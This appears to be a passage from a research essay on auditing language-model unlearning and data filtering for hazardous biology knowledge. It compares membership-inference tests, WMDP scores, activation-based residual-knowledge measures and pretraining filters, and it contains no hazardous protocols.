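| | Model supplies the content | Model does not supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Test detects the document** | Text repeated many times in training | Text that unlearning suppressed without removing every trace |
| **Test does not detect the document** | Facts that many other documents contain | Facts that a filter removed from the whole corpus |

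The earlier experiments with repeated texts and canaries suggest that repetition tends to produce both the membership signal and the knowledge. CommonCanvas shows knowledge without membership. Its developers didn't need a test to rule out membership, because they knew which pictures they had used. The biology models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data come close to having neither membership nor knowledge, at least by one measure of knowledge.

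In the remaining case, there is a membership signal but nobody can retrieve the knowledge. One example is the web texts that LiRA detected but nobody could realistically extract. Unlearning is another, and its signal is much stronger.

### Detecting what a model has unlearned

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tester can identify unlearned examples with up to 99% accuracy. *FUMA* (forensic unlearning membership attacks), another version of the same study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the full design.

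In the main experiment, the researchers trained separate copies of Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to each unlearn a single question and its answer. The questions were about either invented authors, whom the model had learned about in fine-tuning, or real public figures, whom it had learned about in pretraining. Unlearning raised the loss on the chosen answer while keeping the loss on other answers low, and changed only a small set of added LoRA weights. After 600 passes, the model typically gave a different but plausible answer.

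The tester received an unlearned model and five questions without their answers, and had to pick the question that the model had unlearned. The questions came from all topics in the easy version and were all about the same person in the hard version. The table gives the share of correct first choices across about 100 models.

| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
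| Loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the LoRA weights relative to the other weights | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Mou and colleagues think unlearning creates a sharp bump in the loss around the chosen question, which shows up in the gradient even when the loss looks ordinary. The best method was still right 98% of the time with 1,000 candidate questions. When the tester had only a list of public figures, the method ranked the people first, then the questions about the top three, and found the right question out of 2,878 for 90% of the models.

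An auditor may not be able to run the test that reached 99%. It compares the LoRA weights with the rest, so the auditor needs to know which weights the developer added, and a developer can merge them into the rest before release. With gradients from the other weights alone, the tester was right 32.7% of the time in the same five-question task. Comparing each question's loss before and after unlearning was right 49.3% of the time, but it requires the model from before unlearning.

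In the experiment, the researchers counted an answer as forgotten when the model's reply no longer matched it, so the model may have kept information that a differently worded question would bring out. The signal comes from the unlearning itself and would probably appear even if the developer had unlearned a question whose answer the model never knew, so it is not evidence that a document was in the original training data.

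An auditor could therefore use such a test to check whether a developer ran an unlearning procedure on the topics it listed. A strong signal would support the developer's account, whereas in an ordinary membership test it would contradict a claim that the developer had filtered the data. Neither result would show whether the model can still describe the mutations in the H5N1 paper.

### Scores on hazardous knowledge

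Researchers test what a model knows about a dangerous subject by asking it questions. Li and colleagues created the WMDP questions and proposed an unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text. They report that RMU reduced the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, from 63.7% to 31.2%. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four choices. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point.

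The model now answers fewer questions correctly, but some of the drop may have nothing to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that knew no biology could score well above 31.2% if it had learned this habit from other tests. RMU seems to have disrupted the model's test-taking as well as its use of what it knew, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed to the drop.

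O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test. One drops the questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other choices, so it cannot compare them to spot the odd one out.

A low score after unlearning may not last, even on a strict test. Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, which is a reason to examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

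### Traces in internal representations

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) measures the information about the forget set in a model's internal activations. The test uses the model from before and after unlearning.

1. Give both versions a mixture of texts from inside and outside the forget set, and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
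2. Train a simple classifier on each version's activations to predict which texts are in the forget set, and require the two classifiers to agree.
3. Calculate how much information about the forget set they can both recover. This is called residual knowledge.
4. Subtract it from the total information in the original model. The remainder, called unlearned knowledge, is what the procedure removed.

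In symbols, where Y is whether a text belongs to the forget set and B is the original model's activations,

I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

If half of the texts come from the forget set, the information I ranges from 0 bits, which allows only guessing, to 1 bit, which allows perfect identification.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning facts about invented authors. Forget quality is a standard measure of how closely the outputs match those of a retrained model, and its best value is 1.

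| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 |

If the texts were evenly split and the classifier made both kinds of mistake equally often, 0.41 bits would correspond to identifying about 86% of texts correctly. RMU's 0.08 bits would correspond to about two-thirds, and the retrained model's 0.002 bits to about 53%. The two scores sometimes rank methods differently. On a Gemma model, NPO had a higher forget quality than RMU (0.73 compared with 0.56) but left about three times as much residual knowledge.

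The name "residual knowledge" can mislead an auditor of hazardous data, because the measure is a membership signal. It measures whether the model's activations reveal that a text belonged to the forget set, and they could reveal this even if the model couldn't repeat any of the facts in the text. Conversely, if a developer perfectly unlearned one of the twenty papers, the residual knowledge for that paper would be about zero, but the model would still be able to give the protocol, which it learned from the other nineteen.

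The activation-based measure seems related to recoverable content. Across three families of models, its correlation with how often researchers could recover suppressed answers was between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a membership test that uses no reference models. Activations may therefore be a better warning sign than output probabilities, although a correlation across a set of models is weak evidence about any one of them.

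Goel and colleagues suggest that a value close to zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning, but their method gives only a lower bound on the information that remains. A high value is good evidence that unlearning was incomplete, while a low one may only mean that a simple classifier failed to find what was there. Their experiments used invented authors, news articles and text related to Harry Potter, and covered only knowledge from fine-tuning. They did not test how much virology knowledge remains after unlearning with RMU.

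### Filtering a whole subject

The most direct evidence about removing hazardous knowledge comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered a whole subject out of the data before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models of the same design from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens richer in scientific and instructional material.

The strong filter removed every document containing at least two words from a blocklist. This removed 8.4% of the web text and 9.4% of the later material. The weak filter treated the web text the same way, but it removed only 5.0% of the later material because it used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed. The next table gives scores on the two stricter WMDP tests and the average of four general benchmarks.

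| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the test scored each answer separately, both filtered models were about as accurate as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This remaining advantage may come from test-taking habits or from biology that the filters missed. The difference between the two filtered models' scores is within the sampling error for tests of this size.

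Removing the knowledge took much more than deleting a list of papers. The strong filter discarded about one web document in twelve, many of them presumably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. A developer who deleted only the auditor's 500 papers would have left nearly all of the filtered text in place.

The filtered models also withstood more fine-tuning on hazardous material than models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the WMDP biology papers, and report more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text left their biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if the models had never learned the material.

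Filtering does not prove that a model is safe, because a filtered model could still answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The models tested were also much less capable than current ones, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the full biology test. A more capable model might infer more from the text that remains after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues add that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very many in absolute terms, and that attacks like theirs can give only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour.

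One can also treat the filtered and unfiltered models as an out-model and an in-model for an entire subject, though O'Brien and colleagues don't describe them this way. Filtering removes all twenty papers at once, along with the reviews and theses that repeat them, so comparing the two models measures the effect that testing one paper at a time misses.

The pair of filtered and unfiltered models couldn't replace LiRA's reference models, because LiRA needs many models of each kind. The pair would also be a poor test of any one document. If the unfiltered model had a lower loss on the H5N1 paper, the cause could be training on the paper itself or on thousands of related documents. The filter removed documents by subject, so the paper may not have been in either model's training data.

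### What a capability score cannot attribute

An auditor who uses WMDP still has reason to run membership tests, because a capability score does not show which documents a developer used.

One WMDP question asks which mutations appeared consistently when H5N1 spread through the air in a mammalian model, which is the subject of the auditor's paper. A model could have learned the answer from the paper, a review, a news report or a copy of the benchmark. A developer who had promised to filter out the paper could therefore attribute a correct answer to one of the other sources. The score would not contradict the developer's claim to have removed the paper, but a high rank for a canary planted in it would, provided that the canary appeared nowhere else.

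A low score doesn't show that a developer filtered its data either. Suppose two developers each claim to have filtered out the 500 papers, and both models score 34%. One did filter them out, but the other trained on all 500 and suppressed the answers afterwards. The second developer's claim is false, and somebody may later recover the suppressed answers from its model.

O'Brien and colleagues report that several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but as of 2025 none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. This is a good reason to want such checks, because without those details outsiders have little evidence besides the developer's word and whatever traces the documents left in the model.

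A developer that promises to remove the influence of particular papers from a model can break that promise even if the model never answers a dangerous question. Du and colleagues detected failures of this kind by running a test on mislabelled comments, and no test of biological knowledge could have detected them.

### Audits that nobody seems to have published

A limited literature search found no audit that ran a likelihood-ratio test on hazardous papers, or on a model that had unlearned them, and measured the model's knowledge at the same time. Such an audit would make the argument in this section easier to judge. The closest work uses harmless data. Du and colleagues applied a likelihood-ratio test to invented comments, and Mou and colleagues mention WMDP only as a possible extension of their work.

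Researchers who work on unlearning in language models have practical reasons not to use these tests. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) cites the computation required by the strongest tests and the near-random results of less demanding ones. It also notes that privacy is not one of its aims. A researcher who only wants a model to stop answering dangerous questions may not care whether a trace of each document remains.

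An auditor could make a first attempt with less work by starting from a filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues released, fine-tuning many copies on random halves of the WMDP biology papers, and having each copy unlearn its half. Because the starting model had little previous exposure to the subject, the out-models would be closer to models never trained on the papers than copies of an ordinary model would be. Running U-LiRA and the strict WMDP tests on the same copies would show how often the membership signal disappears while the knowledge stays. As with any test on fine-tuned models, the result would be only weak evidence about papers that appeared once in a model's pretraining data.
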